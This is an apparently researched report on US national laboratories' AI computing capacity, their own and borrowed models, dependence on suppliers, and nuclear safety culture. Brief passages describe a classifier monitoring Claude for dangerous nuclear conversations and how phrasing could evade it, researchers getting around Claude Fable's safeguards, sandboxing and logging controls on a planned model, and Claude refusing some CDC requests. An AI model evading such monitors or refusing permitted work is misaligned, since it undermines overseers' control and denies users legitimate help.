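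Software causes more trouble because most AI developers write and tune their code for NVIDIA chips. TOP500 (2026) lists El Capitan and Frontier as using AMD chips and Aurora as using Intel chips. The common programming tools work on all three makes, but engineers often have to rewrite the most heavily tuned code to make it run well on a different make. Equinox and Solstice would avoid this problem because they would use NVIDIA chips.

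Chips also break. This affects simulations too, but a large training run may occupy the whole machine for months. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Developers regularly save copies of the weights and restart from the latest copy, and they need software that finds and replaces a faulty chip within minutes.

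None of this rules out training on the existing machines. Oak Ridge researchers reported in 2023 that about 3,000 of Frontier's chips, less than a tenth of the machine, reached 32% of their rated speed on a model with a trillion parameters. That is close to the assumption in the table. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier also took the top three places on a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic, according to TOP500 (2025). But few commercial clusters enter it, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the laboratories compare with companies.

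### Sharing the machines

Oak Ridge and Argonne run their open machines, including Frontier and Aurora, for outside scientists, whereas a commercial developer can give most of a cluster to one model. About 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora goes to INCITE, a yearly competition that chooses roughly 80 projects. Another 20% goes to the Department's priorities, and laboratory managers hand out the rest, often in small amounts to people who want to test their code. As a result, hundreds of projects share each machine, and a single job can usually run for no more than about a day before it has to rejoin the queue. Companies can also apply, and they generally pay nothing if they publish their results and the full cost if they keep them private.

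A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy Frontier for 63% of a year, more time than all its INCITE projects receive combined. The Department could order Oak Ridge to make room, but astronomers, chemists and climate scientists would lose their time on the machine. El Capitan would be even harder to free up, because NNSA needs it for nuclear weapons work.

Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half go to paying customers, public or private. (A node-hour is one hour on a server with eight chips.) AMD will use some of the paid half for its own development and testing. Customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough for about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, which is close to the European threshold.

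The Genesis Mission's half of Lux is too small for a frontier training run. It provides 1.75 million node-hours a year, and training a model just over California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2 million, even with 8-bit arithmetic. The mission would have to cancel all its other work on Lux for more than a year to train that one model. Lux is much better suited to fine-tuning and to modest-sized scientific models. A run of 10²⁴ operations, for example, would use about 1% of the mission's yearly share.

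Argonne's page does not give the share of Equinox or Solstice that will be available to companies. Verdict reports that industry will take part in Solstice and contribute uses for it. If companies get half of Solstice, as they do with Lux, the laboratories could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run on the other half in about a month.

### The commercial clusters

Most of the largest AI clusters are not on the TOP500 list because their owners have little reason to spend time on a physics benchmark. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system, was seventh in June 2026 with 561 petaflops, but companies have built far larger clusters since it first appeared in 2023. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects this to AI data centres, which are taking so much new hardware that traditional supercomputers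 get lower priority.

Amazon said in October 2025 that a cluster it had built for Anthropic was running nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. At their rated 16-bit speed, the chips could together perform 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and Lux together reach about 1.2 × 10²⁰, just over a third of that. The Anthropic cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 10 days at 35% efficiency.

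Companies had larger plans for 2026. Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, would start with 550,000 Blackwell chips, more than five times the number planned for Solstice. Solstice would have been one of the world's largest AI clusters if it had opened when the Department announced it in October 2025, but it falls further behind the largest clusters with each year of delay.

Even so, Solstice could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 73 days. Lux would need more than two years using 8-bit arithmetic. A laboratory with full use of Solstice could train a model as capable as those near the frontier in 2025, using data that no company is allowed to see. The laboratory would struggle to match the best models of 2027, whose developers will have several times as many chips and will have used them for many experiments beforehand.

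The laboratories could also rent chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours on Blackwell chips, which would cost roughly $100 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. This is about a tenth of what all the laboratories together spend each year on research of their own choosing. A laboratory would therefore not need to own a cluster for a single run, but staying at the frontier would require paying for larger runs repeatedly.

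### Staff and pay

The laboratories can buy chips more easily than they can hire people who know how to train a frontier model. The contractors that run the laboratories can pay more than the civil service, but they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company. AI researchers there typically earn between $100,000 and $250,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few leading researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years. Hiring is even harder for the weapons laboratories, because most of their technical jobs require a security clearance, which is normally limited to US citizens, and many of the best AI researchers are foreign.

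The laboratories are strongest at running the hardware. Their staff have kept machines with tens of thousands of chips working for years, and they know how to divide a calculation among the chips. They have much less experience with preparing trillions of tokens of general text or with reinforcement learning. Few people outside the commercial developers have done either at this scale, and those companies now publish little about how they do it.

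## The models the laboratories train, adapt and borrow

A laboratory can do useful work with AI without training a frontier model. It can train a smaller model from scratch, choosing the data and design itself, or adapt someone else's model, usually by fine-tuning the weights. It can give its staff access to a company's model, either on a government computer or through the company's cloud service. It can also evaluate a company's model, for example by testing whether it would help someone build a weapon.

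A laboratory has very different amounts of control in these roles, depending mainly on who holds the weights. The table compares the main cases.

| Model | What it does | Laboratories' role | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT | Language models for science | Training | Argonne |
| AERIS and MProt-DPO | Weather forecasts; protein design | Training | Argonne and its research partners |
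| Genesis-Science-1 | Planned open-weight model for scientific computing | Supplying data, tasks and tests | Arcee AI until release, then anyone with a copy |
| "DOE and NNSA-tuned" reasoning models | Company models with further training | Adapting | Not public |
| OpenAI's models at Los Alamos | General reasoning | Hosting a copy | OpenAI owns them; Los Alamos holds a copy |
| Claude at Livermore and Berkeley | General assistant | Hosting through a cloud service | Anthropic |
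| Nuclear classifier for Claude | Flags dangerous conversations | Evaluating | Anthropic |

### AuroraGPT

Argonne's AuroraGPT is the laboratories' best-known attempt to train language models from scratch. It is named after Aurora, Argonne's largest supercomputer. Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, describes it as an internal project that Argonne funds from its discretionary research budget. The long-term goal is a large model that handles several kinds of data, reasons about science and "can generate novel insights". According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview*, eight working groups are building a series of models, each with more parameters or more training data than the one before. The team is supposed to use what it learns from each model to design the next.

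TechRadar's early article *The GPT to rule them all* reported that Argonne was training a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, though at that point the team was only testing on 64 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes (servers with six main chips each). By July 2024 the plan was to start with three models of 7 billion parameters, according to a log kept by the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson.

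Argonne did train a model of that size, which Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* calls AuroraGPT-7B-2T for its 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The slides of another talk, also titled *AuroraGPT*, include a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. Its training remained stable through 7 trillion tokens on both 256 nodes and 520 nodes (about 5% of the machine).

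Each of these runs took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Argonne was repeating, on unusual hardware, work that companies had already done and moved on from. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, also had 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens.

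Much of the training data was also available to companies. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) list Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, code and encyclopaedia articles, along with scientific journals, medical papers and the Department's archive of technical reports. They also list structured data from fields such as fusion, climate and particle physics. Such data could distinguish a laboratory's model, but much of it needs cleaning and labelling before training. Zhang reports that Gil, speaking to Congress in December 2025, called data "the heart of the equation" and wanted to prepare it field by field.

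AuroraGPT's clearest results so far are in engineering. The team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 to Aurora's Intel chips, which meant changing the sizes of the model's inner layers. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reports that the team also cut a data-preparation step from about an hour to two minutes. In addition, the team wrote tools that convert saved weights between the formats of different training programs. The facility calls AuroraGPT "an ambitious pilot project" to develop methods for other scientists, which seems fair. The project has given some of Argonne's staff practice in preparing trillions of tokens and keeping a long training run going.

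The project continues with computing time from INCITE, the yearly competition for use of the Department's open supercomputers. The trillion-parameter model does not seem to have appeared.

Aurora can handle much larger models. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel (2026) describe tests there in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The team's largest model had 220 billion parameters, with about 10 billion active at a time. The researchers scaled training from 384 "tiles" (half-chips) to 12,288, about a tenth of Aurora. With 32 times as many tiles, training ran about 29 times faster, which is very good for a machine of this kind.

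The 220-billion-parameter model was trained on only 100 billion tokens, less than one for every two parameters. Training took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a fourteenth of what Argonne used for its 7-billion-parameter model. A model trained so briefly would be poor at most tasks, but the Intel team was testing its software and the computer, which Argonne provided.

### Weather and proteins

The laboratories come much closer to the state of the art with models built for a single subject. In 2025 researchers at Argonne and partner institutions presented AERIS, a weather model with versions ranging from 1.3 billion to 80 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible forecast remains. Repeating the process with different noise gives a range of forecasts, so meteorologists can see how uncertain the outlook is. The team trained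 it on a reconstruction of past global weather and ran it on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes at about 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second).

AERIS has 80 billion parameters, which is large for a weather model. In its developers' own comparison, it outperformed the European weather centre's main ensemble forecast, which uses conventional physics simulation. Its predictions also remained stable for 90 days, but that does not mean they were accurate, since nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day three months ahead.

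MProt-DPO, another Argonne project, designs proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that scientists write as a string of letters, so a model can learn to predict the letters much as a language model predicts words. The researchers then train the model on pairs of proteins, one of which did better in an experiment or simulation, adjusting the weights to make the better protein more likely relative to the worse one. Commercial developers train chatbots with the same method, using people or other models to choose the better answer. For proteins, the laboratories can use physics calculations, which they are very good at, to make the choice. *AuroraGPT* gives results for a version of MProt-DPO with 3.5 billion parameters on more than 38,000 of Aurora's tiles.

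Both models compete with other scientific models rather than with commercial chatbots, since neither could write an essay or debug a program. Some of those competitors come from companies. Google DeepMind, for example, makes well-known models for both weather and proteins.

### Genesis-Science-1

In August 2026 the Department announced a general scientific model of its own. The Department's *U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative* (2026) describes a family of open-weight models for science that researchers can download and adapt. The first is to be Genesis-Science-1. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models*, Gil called it "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories".

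Arcee AI, a small American developer of open-weight models, will do most of the development of Genesis-Science-1, the Department's first open model. In *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company says it will secure the computing, curate the training data, carry out pretraining and later training, and release the model. Arcee has to secure the computing even though the laboratories own three of the four fastest supercomputers in the world. Scientists at the laboratories will supply material, choose realistic research tasks, design tests and judge whether the model's work is sound.

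The laboratories' contribution could still make the model unusual. Arcee wants to train Genesis-Science-1 in "workbenches" that reproduce the state of a real project, with an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting error logs. The model would have to decide which result to trust, what to run next and when to start again. Most AI training tasks instead have a clear question and an answer that a computer can check. Companies have little material for such workbenches because scientists rarely publish their failed runs.

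The model will use its tools inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the system will record every command and change to the code. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. Arcee also promises that the model will not get "blanket access" to the Department's systems. These controls are part of the software around the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that software.

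Universities, companies and laboratories can offer data, tasks and tests through a website at Argonne. Applicants initially send only descriptions, including who owns the material and how others may use it. The US Department of Energy then puts each offer through five gates:

1. scientific fit
2. rights and handling
3. expert and evaluation readiness
4. technical integration
5. final programme selection

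The Department runs the review, with advice from academic, laboratory and industry partners. In the first round, applications for pretraining data closed on 14 August, a week after the announcement. Successful applicants had to deliver by 28 August, which left two weeks for all five gates and the delivery. The window for contributing tasks and tests for later training ran from 25 August to 14 September. The Department expects further rounds every three months, so material that missed the first deadline may still reach a later model.

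The gates screen what goes into the model but not what the finished model can do. Material from the laboratories must also pass the Department's usual review before release. That review makes sense for a model anyone can download, but it excludes the secret data that would give a laboratory its strongest reason to build a model instead of buying one.

Arcee does not appear to have released Genesis-Science-1 by early December 2026. On its website for the initiative, the US Department of Energy "unveils" the model in the headline, but still writes below that it "will be" the first of its class. Neither the Department nor Arcee has given the model's size, cost or release date. The best guide is Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²⁴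 operations. That is roughly 16 times the compute used to train AuroraGPT and one seventy-fifth of California's threshold.

The initiative also invites other organisations to contribute open-weight models, either for immediate use or for others to fine-tune. Some future "Genesis models" may therefore be company models that the Department has selected and adapted.

### Adapting other people's models

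The Department's plans for the Genesis Mission rely heavily on fine-tuning. *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet the Department published in April 2026, promises "tuned frontier reasoning models" for the Department and NNSA. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in many steps before they answer. The Department also plans to build agents "atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry" to develop hypotheses, run simulations and carry out experiments.

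The fact sheet does not name the companies or explain who will hold the tuned weights. A company that fine-tunes its model on its own servers can keep the weights secret, but the laboratory has to send it the data. The laboratory can keep its data in-house by doing the training itself, but then the company has to give it a copy of the weights, which are the company's most valuable product. Only the second arrangement is practical for weapons data, unless the company has its own classified computers.

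The same team, with members from all 17 laboratories, will train or adapt models for fields such as chemistry, materials and biology. It plans a searchable repository in which every model, agent and dataset has a short written record. It also wants open tools for testing whether models are robust, scientifically valid and safe.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, which Argonne leads with a $30 million award, does much of the preparatory work. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* describes its task as building "self-improving" models from the Department's data and facilities. The Department has not defined the term there, but it most likely means that a model suggests experiments or simulations and then trains on the results, rather than redesigning itself. Separately, 37 smaller awards pay for preparing existing data and refining models for particular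 sciences.

The award is too small to train a frontier model. Even if the consortium spent all of it on rented chips, it could buy less than a third of a run of 10²⁶ operations, and it also has to pay its staff. Fine-tuning and modest scientific models are much more realistic uses for the money.

Open weights make models easier to adapt. Meta reported in July 2026 that a Genesis project at Berkeley Lab uses its Segment Anything and DINO models. Segment Anything outlines objects in images, and DINO turns images into numerical descriptions that other software can compare. Meta publishes the weights of both, so the laboratory can keep copies and retrain them without sending its images to Meta.

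### Company models inside the laboratories

Laboratory staff mostly use the same models as everyone else for general work such as writing code, reading papers and planning calculations. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, so staff can use the model on secret problems without sending anything to OpenAI.

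A local copy can fall well behind newer models within a year because AI models improve quickly. OpenAI owns the weights and decides whether the laboratory gets a newer version, and someone has to bring each new version onto a network with no internet connection.

Livermore chose a cloud service for its broadest use of AI. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that the laboratory's entire staff would get the enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude. By February 2026, nearly 10,000 people at Livermore had access, and Berkeley Lab also had it, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Access does not show how many people use Claude or how much they rely on it, but the group with access is far larger than the few teams that train models at Argonne.

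The Genesis Mission has increased the number of suppliers. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Google and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic describes its agreement as a multi-year partnership on energy, biology and scientific productivity that could affect work at all 17 laboratories.

### Testing companies' models

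The laboratories also have expertise that the companies need. A commercial developer wants its model to explain nuclear physics to students without helping anyone build a bomb. NNSA knows which details are dangerous, but the developer's staff may not, because the most important ones are secret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that NNSA and Anthropic were working together on a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is heading towards harm. By then they had already spent more than a year working on how to use Claude safely in top-secret settings.

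The classifier was right 96% of the time in testing. Anthropic reports that it caught almost 95% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. These figures imply that about three quarters of the test conversations were harmful. In real use almost none are, so false alarms matter much more than they did in the test. If the test had included 300 harmless conversations, for example, zero false alarms would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 in every million harmless conversations. The test conversations were also synthetic, and a determined person might phrase a request in ways that nobody thought to include.

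Anthropic began by applying the classifier to a small part of Claude's traffic. It also offered the method to other companies. The government gained some influence over a model it had not built, although Anthropic controls the classifier and decides how to respond when it flags something.

In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced tests of whether OpenAI's models could help people carry out practical tasks in a biology laboratory. Los Alamos supplied the biologists and the laboratory, and OpenAI kept the models.

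### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026 showed how quickly the laboratories could lose a supplier. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

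The order reached the laboratories through NNSA. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that NNSA then told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI. NNSA also sent stop-work orders to Anthropic. NNSA pays for most of Livermore's work, so the pause must have affected a large part of the laboratory. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

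The president's order stood for about five weeks. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked it with a *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which took effect a week later. The injunction bound the Department of Energy, among other agencies, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. It also covered instructions to contractors, which employ nearly all laboratory staff. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, restored Anthropic's models to its services. Swift reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (2026) that by 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could use Claude again.

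In her final decision on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the Department of Energy, among other agencies, had acted unlawfully by carrying out the order. The Department may still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons. It is unclear whether Livermore's staff went back to Claude in the same numbers.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case. The case concerned another legal rule, and the judges ruled 2–1 that the Defense Department may remove Claude from its systems and bar it from work done for the department (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling does not cover the Department of Energy's own programmes. But the weapons laboratories also take on military projects, so a scientist may be free to use Claude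 on one project and have to avoid it on another.

The legal position could change again. The government had appealed Lin's injunction, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### Depending on suppliers

The two courts disagreed partly about how much a supplier can control after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on a national security system. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring cannot change what the model does. The company's restrictions on use are contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing them.

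The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might alter the model before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought it reasonable to fear that the company would design Claude to refuse some national security tasks. Lin saw no evidence for this and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If that is right, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google does not solve the technical problem, which is that a laboratory cannot tell from a model's weights what the developer trained it to do, even when it has its own copy.

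Ordinary safety measures can interrupt work too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome. Biologists and chemists at a national laboratory ask similar questions, so they could easily get the same refusals.

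Access was interrupted again in June 2026, this time over computer security, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable returned to general use about two and a half weeks later, but Mythos returned only for government-approved organisations. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. The Claude models had been out for only a few days, so few laboratories can have depended on them. A similar order against an established model would be much more disruptive, particularly at open-science laboratories with many foreign researchers.

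Open weights would prevent this kind of interruption. Arcee AI argues that a laboratory may need to keep one version of a model for years, adapt it and run it on its own computers. Arcee makes open-weight models, so it has an interest in the argument, but the events of 2026 support it. A scientist who wants to repeat an AI-assisted result five years later also needs the same model, and companies regularly retire old ones. Arcee admits that a laboratory with its own copy would still have to design permissions, tests and records. A company that sells access over the internet does some of that work for its customers.

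### Distance from the frontier

In general-purpose AI, the laboratories mainly host models. Thousands of staff have had access to commercial models, and the Department also intends to build its agents on them. Training from scratch is more important in subjects like weather and proteins, where a model with a few billion parameters can be among the best in its field. The laboratories also evaluate models in ways that companies cannot on their own, but this work produces advice and influence rather than a model.

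None of the laboratories meets the definition of a frontier developer. AuroraGPT is about three years behind in size and training data, and xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 6,000 times as much computing power to train. Genesis-Science-1 could narrow that gap considerably if Arcee trains it at the scale of Trinity Large. It would still be far from the frontier in general ability, although it might be very good at the scientific computing tasks that the laboratories help design.

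Tuning company models will bring the laboratories closest to the frontier, because the tuning starts from the best models available. The advantage lasts only until a company releases a better model. A laboratory then has to get access to the new model, repeat the tuning and test the agents again, or continue with an older model.

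## Nuclear safety culture: its rules and its record

The laboratories' long experience with deadly materials is the best argument that they would develop AI carefully. Their safety rules are much stricter than those of most workplaces, but they have still had serious accidents, and the Department has been rewriting many of the rules since 2025.

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that lead an organisation to put safety before output when the two conflict. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, when investigators wanted a name for failings that went beyond faulty equipment and individual mistakes. The Department of Energy's *DOE Safety Culture* calls for values "deeply, strongly, and consistently held by managers and workers".

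A safety rule might limit how much plutonium a technician may keep in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. Safety culture affects whether the technician respects the limit when the job is running late, and whether a colleague who notices a breach reports it. An inspector can weigh the plutonium but has to judge the culture from interviews, surveys and past incidents.

Security is protection against deliberate acts such as theft, sabotage and spying. It sometimes conflicts with safety, since a locked door that keeps out a thief also slows people escaping a fire.

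### Permission to work

The Department's general method is Integrated Safety Management, which it adopted in the 1990s. The Department of Energy's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) lists five functions. For a team that wants to melt plutonium in a furnace, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Define the scope of work.** The team states how much plutonium it will melt, where and for what purpose.
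2. **Analyse the hazards.** Specialists consider fire, leaks, radiation and the risk of an accidental chain reaction.
3. **Develop and implement controls.** Engineers add filters and alarms, and managers set a limit on the plutonium in the room.
4. **Perform the work within the controls.** If the job changes, the team goes back to the earlier steps.
5. **Provide feedback and improve.** The team records what went wrong or nearly did, and changes the next job accordingly.

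The Department of Energy (2011) applies the policy behind this method to all its hazardous work. The policy also requires that, before an operation begins, everyone agree on the conditions for starting it.

Nuclear facilities above a certain hazard level also need a safety basis, an approved written analysis of hazards and controls, to operate. Under Part 830 of the Department's regulations, the contractor describes the building and its contents, works out what accidents could happen, and chooses controls to prevent or limit them. The most important controls become binding operating limits. Federal staff review the analysis and may demand changes before they approve it. If the contractor later finds a hazard the analysis missed, or wants to make a change the analysis might not cover, it must check whether it needs new approval.

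Much of the analysis comes down to estimating how much radioactive material people could breathe in:

release = material at risk × share damaged × share that becomes airborne × share small enough to inhale × share that leaks out

Suppose a fire burns 1,000 grams of plutonium. If 0.05% becomes airborne, half of that is small enough to inhale, and a tenth of the inhalable particles escape the building, the release is 0.025 grams. Without working filters, the release could be ten times as large. Analysts then estimate the dose to a person at the site boundary. If the dose comes close to 25 rem, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year, the controls that prevent it must meet the Department's strictest standards.

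Any worker who sees an imminent danger may stop the job. There is no formal penalty for using this authority, but a technician who does so delays colleagues and may annoy the manager who writes performance reviews. Contractors must also file occurrence reports on accidents and many near misses, usually classifying an event within two hours of discovering it. Other sites can read the reports and look for the same fault. A fall in the number of reports may mean that fewer things are going wrong or that fewer people are reporting them.

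Berkeley Lab describes the Department as "both landlord and regulator" and says the Department's safety regime has a lot of oversight and little tolerance for risk. But the Department also wants results, so it has a reason to approve work that an outside regulator might stop.

### An adviser without the power to give orders

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board) in 1988 to deal with this conflict. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), production had come before safety because of Cold War urgency, and reactor accidents such as Chernobyl led lawmakers to doubt that the Department could supervise itself. The Board is independent of the Department and has about 110 staff. It oversees roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities at ten sites and has inspectors based at five of them, including Los Alamos. It does not oversee the civilian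 research that most of the laboratories do.

The Board can investigate, demand information and publish recommendations, but it cannot issue regulations, fine a contractor or close a building. The Secretary of Energy must answer each recommendation in writing but may reject it. The Department rejected a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers from radioactive tritium at the Savannah River Site.

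The Board's latest recommendation, from January 2024, addressed a gap in the safety analysis at Los Alamos. The laboratory moves radioactive material between buildings by road, and the analysis had not considered a truck going over one of the site's steep cliffs. The Department agreed to make improvements and planned six deliverables. Its *FY 2025 DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) records that it sent the Board one of them in August 2025, 19 months after the recommendation.

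### One in a billion

Nuclear weapons have numerical safety standards as well. The military and the Atomic Energy Commission settled on the present figures in 1968, after a series of bomber crashes.

| Situation | Event to prevent | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire | Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per accident |
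| The conventional explosive goes off at any one point | Nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |

The first two limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. The third, the one-point safety rule, requires that a warhead produce almost no nuclear explosion if a bullet or a fire sets off its conventional explosive at a single point. Normally, that explosive goes off in a precisely timed pattern that squeezes the plutonium evenly.

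Choosing the numbers is partly a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, discusses a 1957 Sandia report on "acceptable" probabilities. The report built on an Army study that seems to have used the death toll from natural disasters as its yardstick.

Nobody can test such small probabilities directly. If *n* realistic accidents cause no nuclear detonation, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a detonation in an accident is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million accidents. Showing that weapons meet the lifetime standard would take about three billion weapons, and the United States has built only about 70,000.

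The historical record is too short to give a good estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear detonation. Weaver notes in *One in a Million Given the Accident* that no such detonation has ever occurred, despite numerous accidents and close calls. The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents from 1950 to 1980. That record is consistent with a detonation probability as high as 9% per accident. The crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 do provide some evidence for one-point safety, because conventional explosives went off in several bombs and scattered plutonium without a nuclear explosion.

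Engineers therefore build the argument from the weapon's parts. They put a barrier against stray electricity around the components that fire the detonators. Power can get through only if a switch called a strong link receives a particular pattern of signals, which a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. For example, 24 pulses of two kinds can form about 16.8 million patterns. Engineers also include weak links, parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail in a fire before the barrier does.

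Suppose a weapon has two strong links, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a severe crash. A few thousand tests can support that figure. If the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each link's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared manufacturing fault. The chance that both fail is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends heavily on independence, which is much harder to test than a single link.

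Simulations and tests of whole weapons help look for shared causes. But the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) acknowledged that combined hazards, such as a crash followed by a fire, had not been extensively tested. NTI's *A Perfect Record* adds that risk assessments of an event that has never happened are subjective, may miss some failure modes, and may underweight human error. The one-in-a-million figure may well be right, but it is inferred from the system's careful design and a long chain of assumptions rather than measured from accidents.

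One assumption is that the parts in a weapon match the design. In April 2024 someone questioned this through the confidential reporting programme of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board (2025) investigated Sandia, which designs the safety components, and the Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts. It found no immediate safety concern with any component. However, the Kansas City plant had permission, without adequate technical justification, to use more than 300 measuring gauges that might not have been accurate enough. Engineers also approved several departures from one component's design separately, and nobody had to assess their combined effect before the component was in use.

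About 40 people gave interviews. Several at Sandia said that managers had retaliated against them for raising concerns, or that they feared retaliation. They described losing duties, getting poor reviews and being left out of important meetings. Many interviewees had never heard of the Department's programme for reporting concerns. The Board warned that the sample might not represent Sandia as a whole. But few people have the clearance and knowledge to spot a fault in a weapon component, so serious faults could go unreported if even a few of them are afraid to speak up.

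### The accidents

Several of the Department's worst failures happened at production plants, which other contractors run under the same system as the laboratories. Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of warheads. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957, and the fire burned through filters that should have kept the plutonium inside. A similar fire in 1969 spread through gloveboxes that contained flammable plastic.

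Edward Martell, a chemist at a nearby atmospheric research centre, tested the soil outside Rocky Flats after the second fire and found plutonium. Officials traced much of it to leaking drums of waste oil that the plant had stored outdoors for years. In 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

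At Los Alamos in August 2011, technicians put eight plutonium rods side by side on a table to photograph them. Plutonium gives off neutrons, which can split nearby plutonium atoms and release more neutrons. With enough plutonium in one place, this reaction sustains itself and produces a burst of radiation that can kill everyone near it. A few more rods on the table would have been enough to start such a reaction, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017).

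The placement of the rods had already broken the safety limits, and the supervisor who noticed them then broke the emergency procedure by telling a technician to move them apart. The rules required everyone to leave, because a human body reflects neutrons back into the plutonium and a hand reaching for a rod can start a chain reaction.

Many of the laboratory's specialists in preventing chain reactions left, and federal reviewers and the Board's staff kept finding weaknesses in this part of its safety programme. In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, stopped most work in the plutonium building, and some of it did not resume for more than three years. The stoppage counts in the laboratory's favour because he halted important weapons work before anyone died, but it came almost two years after the photograph.

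In 2014, a waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. The waste contained nitrate salts, which help other materials burn. Specialists had recommended a mineral absorbent for the liquid in the waste, but the written procedure called for an organic one. The packers used wheat-based cat litter, which acted as fuel. Reviews that should have caught the error did not.

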